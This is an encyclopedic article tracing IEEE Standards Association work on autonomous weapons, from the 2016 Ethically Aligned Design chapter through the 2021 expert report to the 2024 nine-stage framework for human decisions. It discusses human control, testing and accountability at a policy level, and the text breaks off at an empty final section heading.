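# The IEEE Standards Association's research group on AI and autonomy in defence systems

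## Autonomous weapons in Ethically Aligned Design, 2016 to 2019

The IEEE SA Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI in Defense Systems consisted of volunteer experts working under the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). In October 2024 it published a white paper with a framework on where people make decisions during the life of a military system that uses AI. Autonomous weapons had entered IEEE SA's work in 2016, when other volunteers drafted a chapter on them for *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE left that chapter out of the finished book in 2019.

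### IEEE and the terms of the debate

The weapons chapter first appeared in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), draft guidance on ethics in AI. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that then had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries. IEEE SA develops the organisation's technical standards, the most familiar of which is 802.11 (Wi-Fi).

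A standard is a set of requirements precise enough to check a product or procedure against. At IEEE SA, a working group drafts the text, a wider group of interested parties votes on it, and a board approves it. A buyer can then write the standard into a contract, and a regulator can refer to it in a rule. A white paper offers analysis and advice. It sets no requirements and goes through no such vote, and readers decide how much weight to give it. Industry Connections is the IEEE SA programme for this less formal work, in which a group studies a question before anyone has proposed a standard, or with no intention of proposing one.

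The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition, and this one is broad. It covers both a ship's gun set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically and a drone that hunts for people. International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought. Among other things, it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage. Meaningful human control is the idea that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon and influence over it to be responsible for what it does. People who accept the phrase disagree about how much understanding and influence is enough.

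The debate over autonomous weapons was several years old when IEEE's volunteers took it up. Righetti et al. (2018) date the first official national policy to November 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. At about the same time, ten non-governmental organisations led by Human Rights Watch formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and demanded a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Talks at the United Nations followed and were still going on in 2016.

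### The Global Initiative

IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems early in 2016, at first under a slightly different name, as an Industry Connections activity. The initiative assigned each subject to a volunteer committee, published the committees' work as an open draft, and asked the public for corrections. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, wrote in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that the volunteers did most of the work by telephone and met once, in The Hague.

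The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out on 13 December 2016, with eight chapters and over one hundred contributors. The committees divided each subject into "issues" and gave provisional advice on them, called "candidate recommendations". Readers had until 6 March 2017 to comment, and the committees were to meet in Austin, Texas, that June to review the comments. The Global Initiative also wanted the draft to lead to formal standards. IEEE had already approved three projects that grew out of the work, beginning with P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design.

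### The weapons chapter of 2016

"Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems" takes up twelve pages of the draft. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, chaired the nine-member committee that wrote it. Several members had already taken public positions on the subject. Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro were co-founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on armed robots. Ryan Gariepy was a co-founder of Clearpath, a robot manufacturer that had publicly opposed "killer robots" in 2014. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Horvitz were also members. None of the nine listed a post in an armed force or a defence ministry; the closest was Catherine Tessier's post at ONERA, the French national aerospace research centre.

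The committee's general advice is mild, and the eleven issues that follow it go much further. It advises technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society, and that audit trails, which record who authorised what, help to secure that control. It also says that people who create these technologies should understand the implications of their work, and that professional codes of ethics should cover work that is meant to cause harm.

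In the strictest of them, the committee called it unethical to design autonomous weapons for use against people, whether soldiers or civilians. Weapons built for that purpose had to be semi-autonomous, with a human operator controlling the critical functions. A hardware interlock, for instance, could physically stop the weapon from firing until the operator released it. The committee wrote that weapons without meaningful human control "should be prohibited". Such control required a commander to be present and aware of circumstances on the ground as they unfolded. That commander could still deploy defensive autonomous weapons against objects, such as incoming missiles.

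Much of this severity came from a worry about scale. If an attack no longer needs more people to manage more weapons, a very small group can mount a very large one, and the committee wrote of "scalable weapons of mass destruction". With fewer people needed to agree to an attack, fewer would have the chance to refuse an unlawful order. Adoption by the major powers would set a dangerous precedent, since a software upgrade or a successful hack could shift the military balance overnight. Two opposing systems might also react to each other faster than anyone on either side could follow, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. To limit escalation, the committee suggested small magazines, limits on how many machines operate together, "circuit breakers" and channels for adversaries to communicate. To prevent anonymous attacks,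 it wanted markings on the weapon, inside it and in its software to identify whoever deployed it. To slow proliferation, it wanted makers to know their customers and design against tampering.

The committee was most practical on definitions. It proposed using "autonomy" only for the delegation of decisions to a machine, and considering each function separately, because a weapon may search for targets by itself but leave the choice among them to a person. It then examined the phrase "in the loop". Suppose a weapon requests permission to fire and the operator grants it. If the clearance arrives within a second, it is probably still good, but after several minutes the target may have moved or civilians may have arrived. Having someone re-examine the scene adds to the operator's work at the worst moment, and if the machine does the checking instead, the machine decides which changes matter. It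 is also unclear whether one clearance covers one shot or an attack of any length. The committee offered no answer and proposed a joint workshop of militaries, humanitarian organisations and others to find good practice. The example shows that a rule that "a human approves each attack" leaves open how long an approval lasts and how much it covers.

Accountability raised a similar difficulty. The committee pointed to weapons already in service, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, that detect, assess and intercept incoming missiles or shells within seconds. Once such a system is on, its operators can do little except decide when to switch it off. For autonomous weapons, the committee therefore asked for trustworthy logs of users and their actions, and for displays that let an operator question the system about its goals and reasons, so that it would be fair to hold that operator culpable. It also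 wanted tamper-proof storage for authorisation signals. The hardware that enforces human permission was to be part of the weapon's working hardware, because somebody could remove a separate unit and leave the weapon fully autonomous. A log can prove that somebody gave permission, but not that the person had the time and information to judge, so the committee treated logs as a complement to meaningful control.

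Predictability is harder still, especially for systems that learn. Designers test weapons in simulation, but no simulation covers every situation a weapon may encounter. Nobody can accurately model an adversary's systems, or how the adversary will adapt after seeing the weapon at work. Learning adds further uncertainty because it changes the weapon's own behaviour. The committee advised aiming for predictability in the whole combination of user, system and environment, and making a well-informed human in the loop mandatory. That advice is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx example, where the interception is over in seconds. The exception for defensive weapons against objects removes part of the conflict, but it doesn't make those weapons more predictable.

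The issue closest to IEEE SA's own work was the lack of any standard for design assurance, the evidence a developer assembles to show that a system does what it should. Engineers separate verification, which checks that they built the system to its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification suits the purpose. The committee found no agreed way to verify or validate an autonomous weapon's compliance with law and ethics. It recommended a comprehensive set of test protocols, with humanitarian organisations and AI safety experts contributing to the requirements. The only further reading it offered was an ISO standard on the safety of machinery, which is a considerably different subject. A test engineer can measure how often a machine's emergency stop fails, but whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians depends on a judgement about a particular place and moment,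 and it is not obvious what would count as passing such a test.

The two remaining issues concern engineers. The committee observed that professional codes of conduct govern how members behave but tend to overlook what they make. It wanted the codes to cover members' decisions to work on technologies that threaten humanity, and professional bodies to help members find out whether a project breaches humanitarian or human rights law. It said that engineers whose work contributes to autonomous weapons had to learn about the work's funding, intended use and foreseeable misuse. Knowingly contributing to a semi-autonomous weapon, in which a person still decides, might be justifiable, it added.

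### The 2017 draft and its critics

IEEE received over two hundred pages of comments on the first draft and released a second a year later. Calvo and Peters (2017), in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology*, give the date as 12 December 2017 and count 250 participants from six continents, including themselves. The list of standards projects had meanwhile grown to P7010. IEEE's executive summary of the draft listed work on transparency, algorithmic bias, children's data and measures of well-being, but no project with weapons in its title. The closest was P7009, on fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE also attached a disclaimer that the recommendations were the informed opinions of committee members and did not represent its own position.

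IEEE posted the public comments on this second draft as it received them, in *EADv2 Feedback*. They show several changes to the weapons chapter and how readers responded. The committee had adopted the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon as a working definition. Reyes Jiménez-Segovia, a doctoral researcher in humanitarian law in Seville, noticed that the draft's glossary instead used the definition from the 2012 US directive. She asked for a single definition throughout and preferred the ICRC's because she thought a text meant for all communities should not rest on one country's rules.

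Another addition concerned Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would breach international law. The committee now wanted states to consider such a review whenever somebody adds automated targeting or firing to an existing weapon. This was sensible, since an upgrade can turn a weapon that lawyers have already approved into a different one. A group of engineering students at the University of Virginia agreed, but asked for more detail and for the reviewers to include sociologists and social psychologists. They also wanted a way to identify exactly who had built or operated a component that failed, so that nobody could avoid responsibility.

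A second group of Virginia students was less friendly. They complained that armed forces had contributed very little to the draft, a complaint that fits the membership of the 2016 committee, and recommended planning documents such as the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems. They thought the committee wrong to object to covert use, since armies have always concealed their operations, and urged it to concentrate on making attacks attributable. On a new issue, the use of autonomous weapons by police and private companies, they found that both cited works were by Asaro, and suggested adding the case of a gunman whom police in Texas had killed with a robot in 2016. (Officers controlled that robot remotely, so it is weak evidence about autonomy.)

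The students' best objection was to a requirement that learning systems explain their decisions in terms operators can understand. They cited an experimental self-driving car whose designers could not isolate the reason for any single action. If that is typical of machine learning, the requirement either keeps learning systems out of weapons or has to mean something weaker than explanation. The students asked the committee to say what it meant. A faith and science forum in Ontario asked for a reliable way to shut a system down.

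### The first edition of 2019

The Global Initiative left the weapons chapter out of the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019. In the acknowledgements, it cited "timing reasons" and thanked Asaro, by then the committee's chair, for his leadership. It gave the same explanation for omitting two other draft chapters, one on virtual and augmented reality and one on the safety of artificial general intelligence. All three committees were still at work, and their chapters had yet to complete IEEE's review. Once IEEE accepted them, the chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication. The Global Initiative set no date for this and left open whether the weapons chapter would ever appear.

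One of its ideas did reach the first edition in a general form. IEEE recommended in the executive summary that governments and industry identify the kinds of decisions that nobody should delegate to an autonomous system, and adopt rules that keep those decisions under effective human control.

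## The expert group of 2020 and its report on autonomous weapons

In 2020, a year after IEEE left the weapons chapter out of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE SA convened a new group of experts on the same subject. Governments at the United Nations had by then agreed on a short list of principles for autonomous weapons. The group's job was to consider the obstacles to putting such principles into practice. It gave the title *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems* to its report, which came out in May 2021.

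### The eleven UN principles

The principles came out of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group is made up of national delegations and works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text. It agreed on ten principles in 2018 and added another in August 2019. The treaty's members adopted all eleven that November, and the list is the third annex of the UN's *Final report* (2019) on their meeting.

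International humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, as it does to all other weapons (principle a). A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances (principle e), much as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already required. States should also consider whether the new technology could help them comply with the law (principle h).

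People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons throughout a weapon's lifecycle, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (b). States must ensure accountability, in part by operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control (d). The 2019 addition, which became (c), covers "human-machine interaction", the ways people direct, supervise or interrupt a weapon. That interaction should ensure that any use is lawful, and its extent depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do.

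Two principles come close to engineering guidance. States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapons spread or that terrorists obtain them (f). Design, development, testing and deployment should include risk assessment and measures to reduce risk (g). The rest concern the negotiations. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human (i) or hamper peaceful uses of autonomy (j), and the CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject (k).

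The list is easy to agree with, partly because some governments kept the hardest point, human control, out of it. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports from the talks, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any reference to human control but would accept "consideration of the human element". Article 36 (2019), a British non-profit, complained that principle (c) does not say how to ensure human control. The ICRC (2019) welcomed (c) as a complement to the other ten principles. The Arms Control Association reported that the meeting that adopted the list could not agree to start work on a legal instrument.

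The principles give engineers little to work with. A manufacturer could give hacking only brief thought and still truthfully report that it had considered the risk. In principle (g), the states did not specify how often a weapon may misidentify a target before it is too dangerous to field, or who should decide. The principles still mattered because states had agreed to build on them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that they formed the basis of the UN group's work in 2020, the year IEEE SA brought its own experts together.

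### The authors and their independence

Seven people wrote the 2021 report: Emmanuel Bloch, Ariel Conn, Denise Garcia, Amandeep Gill, Ashley Llorens, Mart Noorma and Heather Roff. Gill, an Indian diplomat, had chaired the UN group in 2017 and 2018, when it wrote the first ten principles, so he was now examining the practical difficulties of a text he had helped to negotiate. Llorens is an engineer and Noorma a physicist. As of 2024, Garcia was a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University. Conn, who went on to lead the research group, is a writer and consultant on science and governance with degrees in English, physics and geophysics, according to her profile at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). Roff had compiled an international database of weapons with some autonomous capabilities.

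Several of them knew the earlier effort or the people behind it. Conn interviewed Roff and Peter Asaro for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which came out two weeks before IEEE's first draft. Asaro later chaired the weapons committee. The biography in Garcia's *The AI Military Race* lists her as a member of the Global Initiative and as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Asaro's campaign group. The new group added someone who had run the intergovernmental talks.

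*A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), the IEEE white paper that followed, describes the group as "a predecessor independent group under IEEE SA auspices". IEEE SA convened the experts and published their report, but the analysis was their own, so a government that quotes the report is citing the experts' views rather than IEEE SA's. Readers easily miss this distinction. Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021), for example, wrote in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* that IEEE SA had commissioned the report, and called it the association's "own contribution" to the international discussion.

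### Ten steps, beginning with definitions

Miracchi, a philosopher, and her co-authors, a political scientist and an engineer, also explained that the group organised the report by dividing its subject into ten roughly sequential steps. Clear technical definitions come first, because lawyers need them to state specific legal obligations. Those obligations support guidelines for designing, developing, testing, operating and verifying the weapons. Miracchi and her colleagues pointed out that each step needs a different mix of expertise, from military doctrine to the design of displays and controls.

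The order makes sense because nobody can write a test for adequate human control until somebody has defined "control" and "adequate". But it also puts the most political step first. States and international bodies have proposed at least a dozen definitions of an autonomous weapon, and a government that wants to keep a particular weapon has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes it. According to Digital Watch, the UN group could not agree on any conclusions in 2021. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report on its later sessions, but *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Engineers can do much of the later work before the first step is settled. For example, a method for detecting that somebody has hacked a weapon is useful whether or not the weapon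 counts as autonomous.

### The technical challenges

Conn explained several of the technical problems to a wider audience in IEEE's magazine, IEEE Spectrum, which ran a series called Autonomous Weapons Challenges. In *How Can We Make Sure Autonomous Weapons Are Used Responsibly?* (2022), she observed that international discussions often focus on whether a machine may lawfully decide to kill. That question is tied to whether people can trust the machine to do what they expect, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful. If engineers can't solve the technical problems, she wrote, the answer to both questions is probably no.

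Different organisations often design and program an autonomous weapon's sensors, communications and onboard computing. Each part can pass its own tests and still behave unexpectedly once it is connected to the others. For example, a camera maker might change how its camera compresses images. People see no difference, but recognition software that another firm trained on the old images begins to misread the new ones, even though both firms have met their specifications. Testing the whole assembly helps only up to a point, because ten parts with three operating modes each can be combined in 59,049 ways, and the weather and the enemy vary too.

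Before they deploy a weapon, armed forces want proof that it acts consistently and legally and won't harm their own soldiers. Commanders probably won't use a weapon they distrust. But a test only shows how the system behaved on the day it was tested. Ordinary software updates weaken that evidence because they can introduce bugs, but each update has a date and a version number, so testers know when to repeat the tests. A weapon that learns from its experience in the field changes without any such marker. Conn warned that users would find these changes much harder to track, and that new information could move a system away from its original goals. She wrote that standardised testing for autonomous weapons "simply doesn't exist".

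An army could switch off learning before deployment. The test results would then still apply, but the weapon could no longer adapt as the enemy adapts to it. Alternatively, the army could let the weapon keep learning and retest it at intervals, but somebody would then have to decide how much change is too much. Legal review has the same problem, because gradual learning involves no single change, such as the fitting of automated targeting, that would call for a new review.

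Hacking is worst when the weapon seems to work normally afterwards. Developers try to guard against intrusions, but Conn asked how a test could detect a successful one, and how a user would know to run it. Ordinary computing offers a partial answer, since a machine can compare its software with a signed copy and refuse to start if they differ. This check catches altered code but misses adversarial attacks, in which an enemy leaves the software alone and feeds it deceptive input, such as a painted pattern that makes a recognition program mistake a truck for a tank. The weapon would pass the check and still attack the wrong vehicle. Knowing when to run a test is harder, because an operator in combat needs some reason to suspect a weapon that reports no faults.

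Communications can also fail, by accident or because the enemy jams them. Many autonomous systems are getting smaller while their need for computing grows, and a small machine may have to navigate, collect data and make decisions without contact with its commanders. Conn asked whether it could keep functioning properly and lawfully for the rest of the mission. If the weapon carries on, it acts on an approval that nobody can withdraw, which is the most extreme case of the weapons committee's old problem of how long a clearance lasts. If it stops or lands where it is, the enemy may recover it, and Conn separately raised the protection of captured data. Flying home avoids both problems, if the weapon can still find its way.

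Software can review images much faster than human analysts and get most of them right, but even when all the equipment works, its errors may affect some groups of people more than others. Conn asked whether it is reasonable to use such software even to help a person identify potential targets. A human who approves each target is only a partial safeguard, because that person chooses from what the software has selected.

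Conn expected weapons to become fully autonomous in small steps, any of which might cross a line without anyone noticing. She suggested looking at each new capability as it appears and asking whether society wants it in a weapon. Four years later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz, one of Miracchi's co-authors, and Lauren Kahn argued similarly that people need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, and that asking whether it is autonomous does not help. Judging each capability separately avoids the dispute over definitions, but each step may look acceptable compared with the one before, so that nobody ever judges their combined effect.

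### Comments and responses

Conn closed her article by asking IEEE members and readers of the magazine to answer a series of questions the group had prepared on the report, since people who build other autonomous systems face many of the same problems. The article was in circulation by 3 November 2022, and the comment period ran until 7 December.

The public record does not show what came of this. There seems to be no collection of comments like the one for the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and no revised edition of the report. When IEEE described the earlier IEEE SA work behind its 2024 framework, it named *Ethically Aligned Design* and the 2021 report but not the comments. The comments may have influenced people who worked on both documents, but there is no way to trace that influence.

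A better documented response came from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, which held a symposium on autonomous military systems on 24 May 2021. Its faculty then decided to draft a reply to the report, starting with a workshop at a large robotics conference in Philadelphia a year later. Prominent roboticists had already signed calls for a ban as individuals, but Miracchi and colleagues thought a position adopted by the whole discipline would carry more weight. They wanted working groups to prepare one for IEEE's robotics society to debate. They had in mind ethical guidelines for designers and technical advice for governments on matters such as meaningful human control. It is unclear whether the working groups produced either.

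### From recommendations to questions

The weapons committee of 2016 had made recommendations to states and engineers, including a prohibition on weapons without meaningful human control. Conn invited her readers to help work out "what can and should be legally acceptable". The committee had also recommended a comprehensive set of test protocols, but six years later Conn reported that no standardised tests existed. For systems that learn, the committee had required a well-informed human in the loop. Conn asked how anyone would keep track of what such a system had become, which that human would need to know.

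The underlying worries changed much less. Both the committee and Conn were concerned about learning systems, adversaries who interfere with a weapon, and the lack of any accepted way to show that a weapon will comply with the law. Conn's article was about weapons that don't work as designed. It does not discuss the committee's fears of mass attacks by very small groups or of machines that escalate a conflict faster than people can follow, which are dangers even if every weapon works as designed.

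The change of tone probably owes much to the assignment. The group started from principles agreed by consensus among governments that had refused to mention human control, so it was badly placed to demand a ban. Asking questions also suited the state of the engineering. A rule that a human must stay in the loop is little use to a designer who has no solution for a jammed radio link, although a list of questions prohibits nothing. The report did not formally replace the chapter. In November 2021, six months after the report came out, Miracchi and colleagues described the Global Initiative's guidance on autonomous weapons as "still under development".

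## The research group and its 2024 framework for human decisions

IEEE SA's Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI in Defense Systems probably began work between 2021 and 2023, but no public source gives the date. IEEE calls the expert group that reported in May 2021 a "predecessor" in its record of the research group's white paper, IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024). The research group existed by 2023, when Ingvild Bode became co-chair, according to *Ingvild Bode*, a staff biography from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR also places the group in Industry Connections, IEEE SA's programme for less formal work.

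### Leaders, members and methods

Bode is a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark and studies how military uses of AI change international norms on the use of force. Ariel Conn, who had helped to write the 2021 report, led the group, according to HCSS and *Ariel Conn*, a profile from GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation in Geneva. UNIDIR lists Bode as co-chair, but *Ingvild Bode*, a biography from RUSI, the British defence institute where she is an associate fellow, lists her as chair. Neither biography says who shared the post, though Conn seems most likely.

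Conn's HCSS profile contains the clearest public statement of the group's mandate. HCSS describes the aim as a "more nuanced framework" for the ethical and technical challenges of AI in defence, which would also keep people responsible and accountable at every stage of a system's life. HCSS counts the 2021 report among the publications "from this effort", as if the two groups had worked on a single project. Conn belonged to both groups and probably saw their work that way.

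Less is clear about the other members. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) cites the white paper as the work of "Sten Allik et al.", but Allik may come first only because the list is alphabetical. Conn and Bode (2025) identify themselves as two of the co-authors in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*. They call the members "diverse experts" but do not say how many came from universities, companies or armed forces, so their description does not show whether soldiers had more influence here than on the 2016 weapons committee, which listed none among its members. Neither Conn and Bode nor IEEE SA, in its public summaries, explains how the group met, divided the drafting or reviewed the result.

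Conn and Bode report that the members learned how little the professions involved knew about one another. Lawyers and political experts could follow the international debate but knew less about the technology and the standards engineers already use early in a project. Engineers understood the technology but not how soldiers would use it later, and they were particularly unfamiliar with international humanitarian law. Both groups were making decisions that depended on the other's knowledge.

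### Looking beyond the moment of attack

IEEE published the 63-page white paper on 4 October 2024. In the abstract, IEEE SA offers the framework to anyone who makes decisions about "autonomous and intelligent systems", especially military ones. It is meant to help them identify the technical matters they must address to meet legal requirements, inform ethical discussion, and work out who is responsible and accountable.

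Conn and Bode use the term "autonomous and intelligent systems", which is much broader than "autonomous weapon system", because the international debate has spread from weapons to logistics, cyber operations and software that supports commanders' decisions. The term includes a program that ranks possible targets for an analyst, even though the program does not fire a weapon. They consider the definition of an autonomous weapon still fuzzy, and give this as one reason to define the roles of the people involved instead. This approach avoids the first obstacle in the expert group's ten steps.

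Conn and Bode object to how debates about responsibility often begin, which is by imagining that a machine misidentifies a target and kills a civilian, then asking who is to blame. They say this wording makes the machine the decision-maker and brings people in only afterwards. They would instead ask who permitted the deployment and how responsibility passed from person to person during development and testing. People have the least control over such a system once it is operating, and far more when they design it, test it and decide whether to buy it.

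For a conventional weapon, examining the moment of use works reasonably well. Conn and Bode assume one of three causes when something goes wrong. The operator or commander made a mistake and answers for it; the weapon was flawed from the start, and its developers or the procurement officers answer for it; or something damaged the weapon, and investigators find out what. This approach depends on the weapon being predictable. A system that uses AI may respond to an unfamiliar scene in a way nobody foresaw, even when it is undamaged and its crew uses it as they were trained to.

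The problem is older than modern AI. Conn and Bode note that at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and such systems with automated targeting have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. Requiring a person to approve each attack may not help much. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. People under stress tend to defer to a computer's output (automation bias), and other people have already shaped that output by choosing and preparing the data.

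UNIDIR had already laid out human decisions in sequence in 2020, in an infographic that showed them as an iceberg. Conn and Bode point out that the infographic starts when political leaders consider using a system that already exists. The research group added decisions from the years before that. Conn and Bode describe the result, which is their own work, as the first detailed framework of its kind.

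### The nine stages

The group divided the lifecycle as follows:

1. Before development
2. Research and development
3. Procurement
4. TEVV, which stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation
5. Considering the human, which covers users' training and how well people and system work together
6. Political and strategic considerations
7. Command and control at the operational level
8. Tactical employment
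9. Review, reuse or retirement

Conn and Bode say the first and fifth stages are the most important for establishing responsibility, and explain only those two in detail. They regard most of the other stages' names as self-explanatory. A hypothetical drone that recognises armoured vehicles can illustrate the kind of decision made at each stage.

Stage 1 has two parts. The first (1a) concerns general legal, ethical and technical questions that arise before anyone has proposed a particular system, such as whether a machine may select a vehicle with people inside it as a target. Conn and Bode place the international talks in this part. They think governments, armed forces and manufacturers should use this period to learn to communicate and to agree on how to assign and record responsibility. They also ask participants to choose their words carefully, because wording that presents the machine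 as the attacker can hide the role of the people who sent it.

In the second part (1b), people make the first decisions about a specific system: why the armed forces want the drone, what it has to do, and what part researchers will play. Military leaders, manufacturers and perhaps policymakers take part, as do AI researchers at universities or companies who may not expect their programs to end up in a weapon. These researchers are a problem for the whole approach. Conn and Bode write that decision-makers at any stage "could and possibly should be held accountable" if their decisions made the outcome worse. But someone who published a method for recognising vehicles in photographs, with road traffic in mind, did not know there was a military decision to make, so it is hard to see how they could fairly be held accountable for an attack.

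At stage 2, engineers choose the images used to train the drone's software. If most of them show tanks in a desert, the drone may do badly in snow. At stage 3, procurement officials decide what evidence to demand from the manufacturer and which weaknesses they will accept. Lawyers are needed at both stages because states must review the legality of weapons they develop or acquire. At stage 4, testers decide how often the drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, and whether the test range resembles the places where the army expects to fight. Conn and Bode reported in October 2025 that common standards for testing such systems still did not exist, a gap the weapons committee had pointed out nine years earlier.

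Stage 5 concerns the people who will use the system. Conn and Bode ask whether users have had enough training on the controls, whether the data reach them in a form and at a speed they can manage, and whether they understand what the system cannot do. They argue that if the answer is no and an attack goes wrong, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and responsibility may move to people who made decisions earlier. The framework's most practical consequence is probably that an officer who sends the drone to a unit without adequate training takes on some of the responsibility for what the unit does with it.

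To check this stage, Conn and Bode recommend Human Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that rates how ready a technology is for people to use. It parallels the scale NASA developed for the maturity of the technology itself. The drone could recognise tanks very well and still get a low rating for human readiness because its alerts appear faster than the crew can read them. The US Department of Defense adopted a standard for these levels in August 2025.

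The next three stages move down the military hierarchy. Political leaders decide whether to use force and whether the drone suits the conflict (stage 6). Commanders at the operational level, who plan campaigns, decide where it may fly and under what rules (stage 7). A unit in the field then launches it (stage 8). Conn and Bode observe that armed forces want such systems partly because they can work where communications fail. Someone therefore has to decide before the launch what the drone may do after it loses contact. Conn and Bode hold that political and military leaders remain responsible for the use of force. But those leaders can judge the drone's reliability only from the documents and demonstrations that developers, testers and buyers have given them.

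At stage 9, the armed forces examine how the drone performed and decide whether to keep, adapt or retire it. Reuse needs particular care. If the army moves a drone it tested in open country to a city, much of the test evidence no longer applies, and the testers have to start again.

### Five activities that never stop

Alongside the stages, the group named five activities that people should repeat throughout the lifecycle:

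- evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns
- assigning responsibility and accountability, and passing on knowledge
- considering the human, through training, education and human-system integration
- TEVV, together with monitoring, updates, interoperability and maintenance
- assessing risks

Conn and Bode consider this what sets the framework apart from most other lifecycle models. They compare it to a "policy knot", a term from computing research for the way policymakers, designers and users keep responding to one another as a technology develops.

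"Considering the human" is on both lists because, according to Conn and Bode, the members thought it too important to appear on only one. At the stage of that name, somebody confirms that users are ready before the system goes into use. The activity is also necessary because that confirmation goes out of date when crews change or a software update rearranges the screen they trained on. For this reason, Conn and Bode want users to receive training throughout the lifecycle. TEVV is on both lists too. Conn and Bode expect testing to reveal problems during development and to continue while the system is in use, so that testers can confirm that old faults are gone and catch new ones early. They also want testers to flag any system that turns its users into "button pushers" who approve whatever appears on the screen.

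Passing on knowledge matters most when a system moves from one organisation to another. If the drone's engineers know that it confuses tractors with tanks in snow, that fact has to reach the buyer, the trainer and finally the crew. Conn and Bode want someone to be responsible at each stage and clear records of who that was. Assaad and Hepworth write that the framework does not explicitly address responsibility, although the word is in the title of the second activity and in IEEE SA's abstract. They also say that the group set out to identify who should be responsible and accountable at every stage, which is closer to how the framework's authors describe it.

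People who use the framework disagree about whether the stages form a sequence. Bode's research team, in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), says that the stages need not occur linearly and warns readers not to confuse them with the lifecycles used in procurement, machine learning or systems engineering. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, count frameworks "developed within the IEEE ecosystem" among the engineering lifecycles, which they describe as linear. Bode contributed to both texts. The reading in *Strengthening Human Agency* fits the nine stages better, because political and strategic considerations are not a phase of engineering, and the numbering suggests that a ministry would always buy a weapon before testing it, which would be a considerable risk.

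A more serious objection is that spreading responsibility across nine stages could make it easier for everyone to disown it. The commander can blame the tester, and the tester can blame the engineer who chose the images. Conn and Bode rely on documentation to prevent this. Good records would make it harder to deny having approved something, but they don't create a duty to answer for the decision. Conn and Bode acknowledge that existing law concentrates on the time of use, and that states may need new rules to hold people from earlier stages accountable. They also concede that their approach may not settle how much human control is enough.

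### What the framework took from earlier IEEE work

IEEE SA states that the group's work "directly relates to and builds on" two earlier efforts, *Ethically Aligned Design* and the 2021 report. It dates *Ethically Aligned Design* to 2019 but links to the second draft, from December 2017. The draft has a chapter on autonomous weapons, with the weapons committee's recommendations, that is not in the 2019 edition, a general book on AI ethics. This makes the draft the more plausible basis for a paper on defence. IEEE SA gives no explanation in the record for the mismatch, which may be a simple mistake.

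IEEE SA does not say which ideas the group took from either source, but some connections are visible. The phrase "autonomous and intelligent systems" comes from the name of the Global Initiative. Conn and Bode recommend that people at stage 1b check which of the IEEE 7000 standards apply, a series that began with the Global Initiative's projects. Their interest in records is similar to the weapons committee's interest in audit trails, but the committee mainly wanted to know who had authorised an attack, while Conn and Bode want to know who made the decisions in the years before it. None of the nine stages includes a prohibition like the one the committee called for on weapons without meaningful human control, although people at stage 1 could still decide not to build such a weapon.

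The link to the 2021 report is easier to establish because Conn worked on both documents. Conn and Bode cite the report for the points that the professions involved do not understand one another well enough and that attempts to develop consistent tests are at a very early stage. The expert group had organised its material as steps for governing autonomous weapons, starting with definitions, whereas the research group followed the stages of a system's life. An engineer or a procurement officer can therefore find the relevant stage without waiting for governments to agree on a definition.

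### Status of the framework and the group

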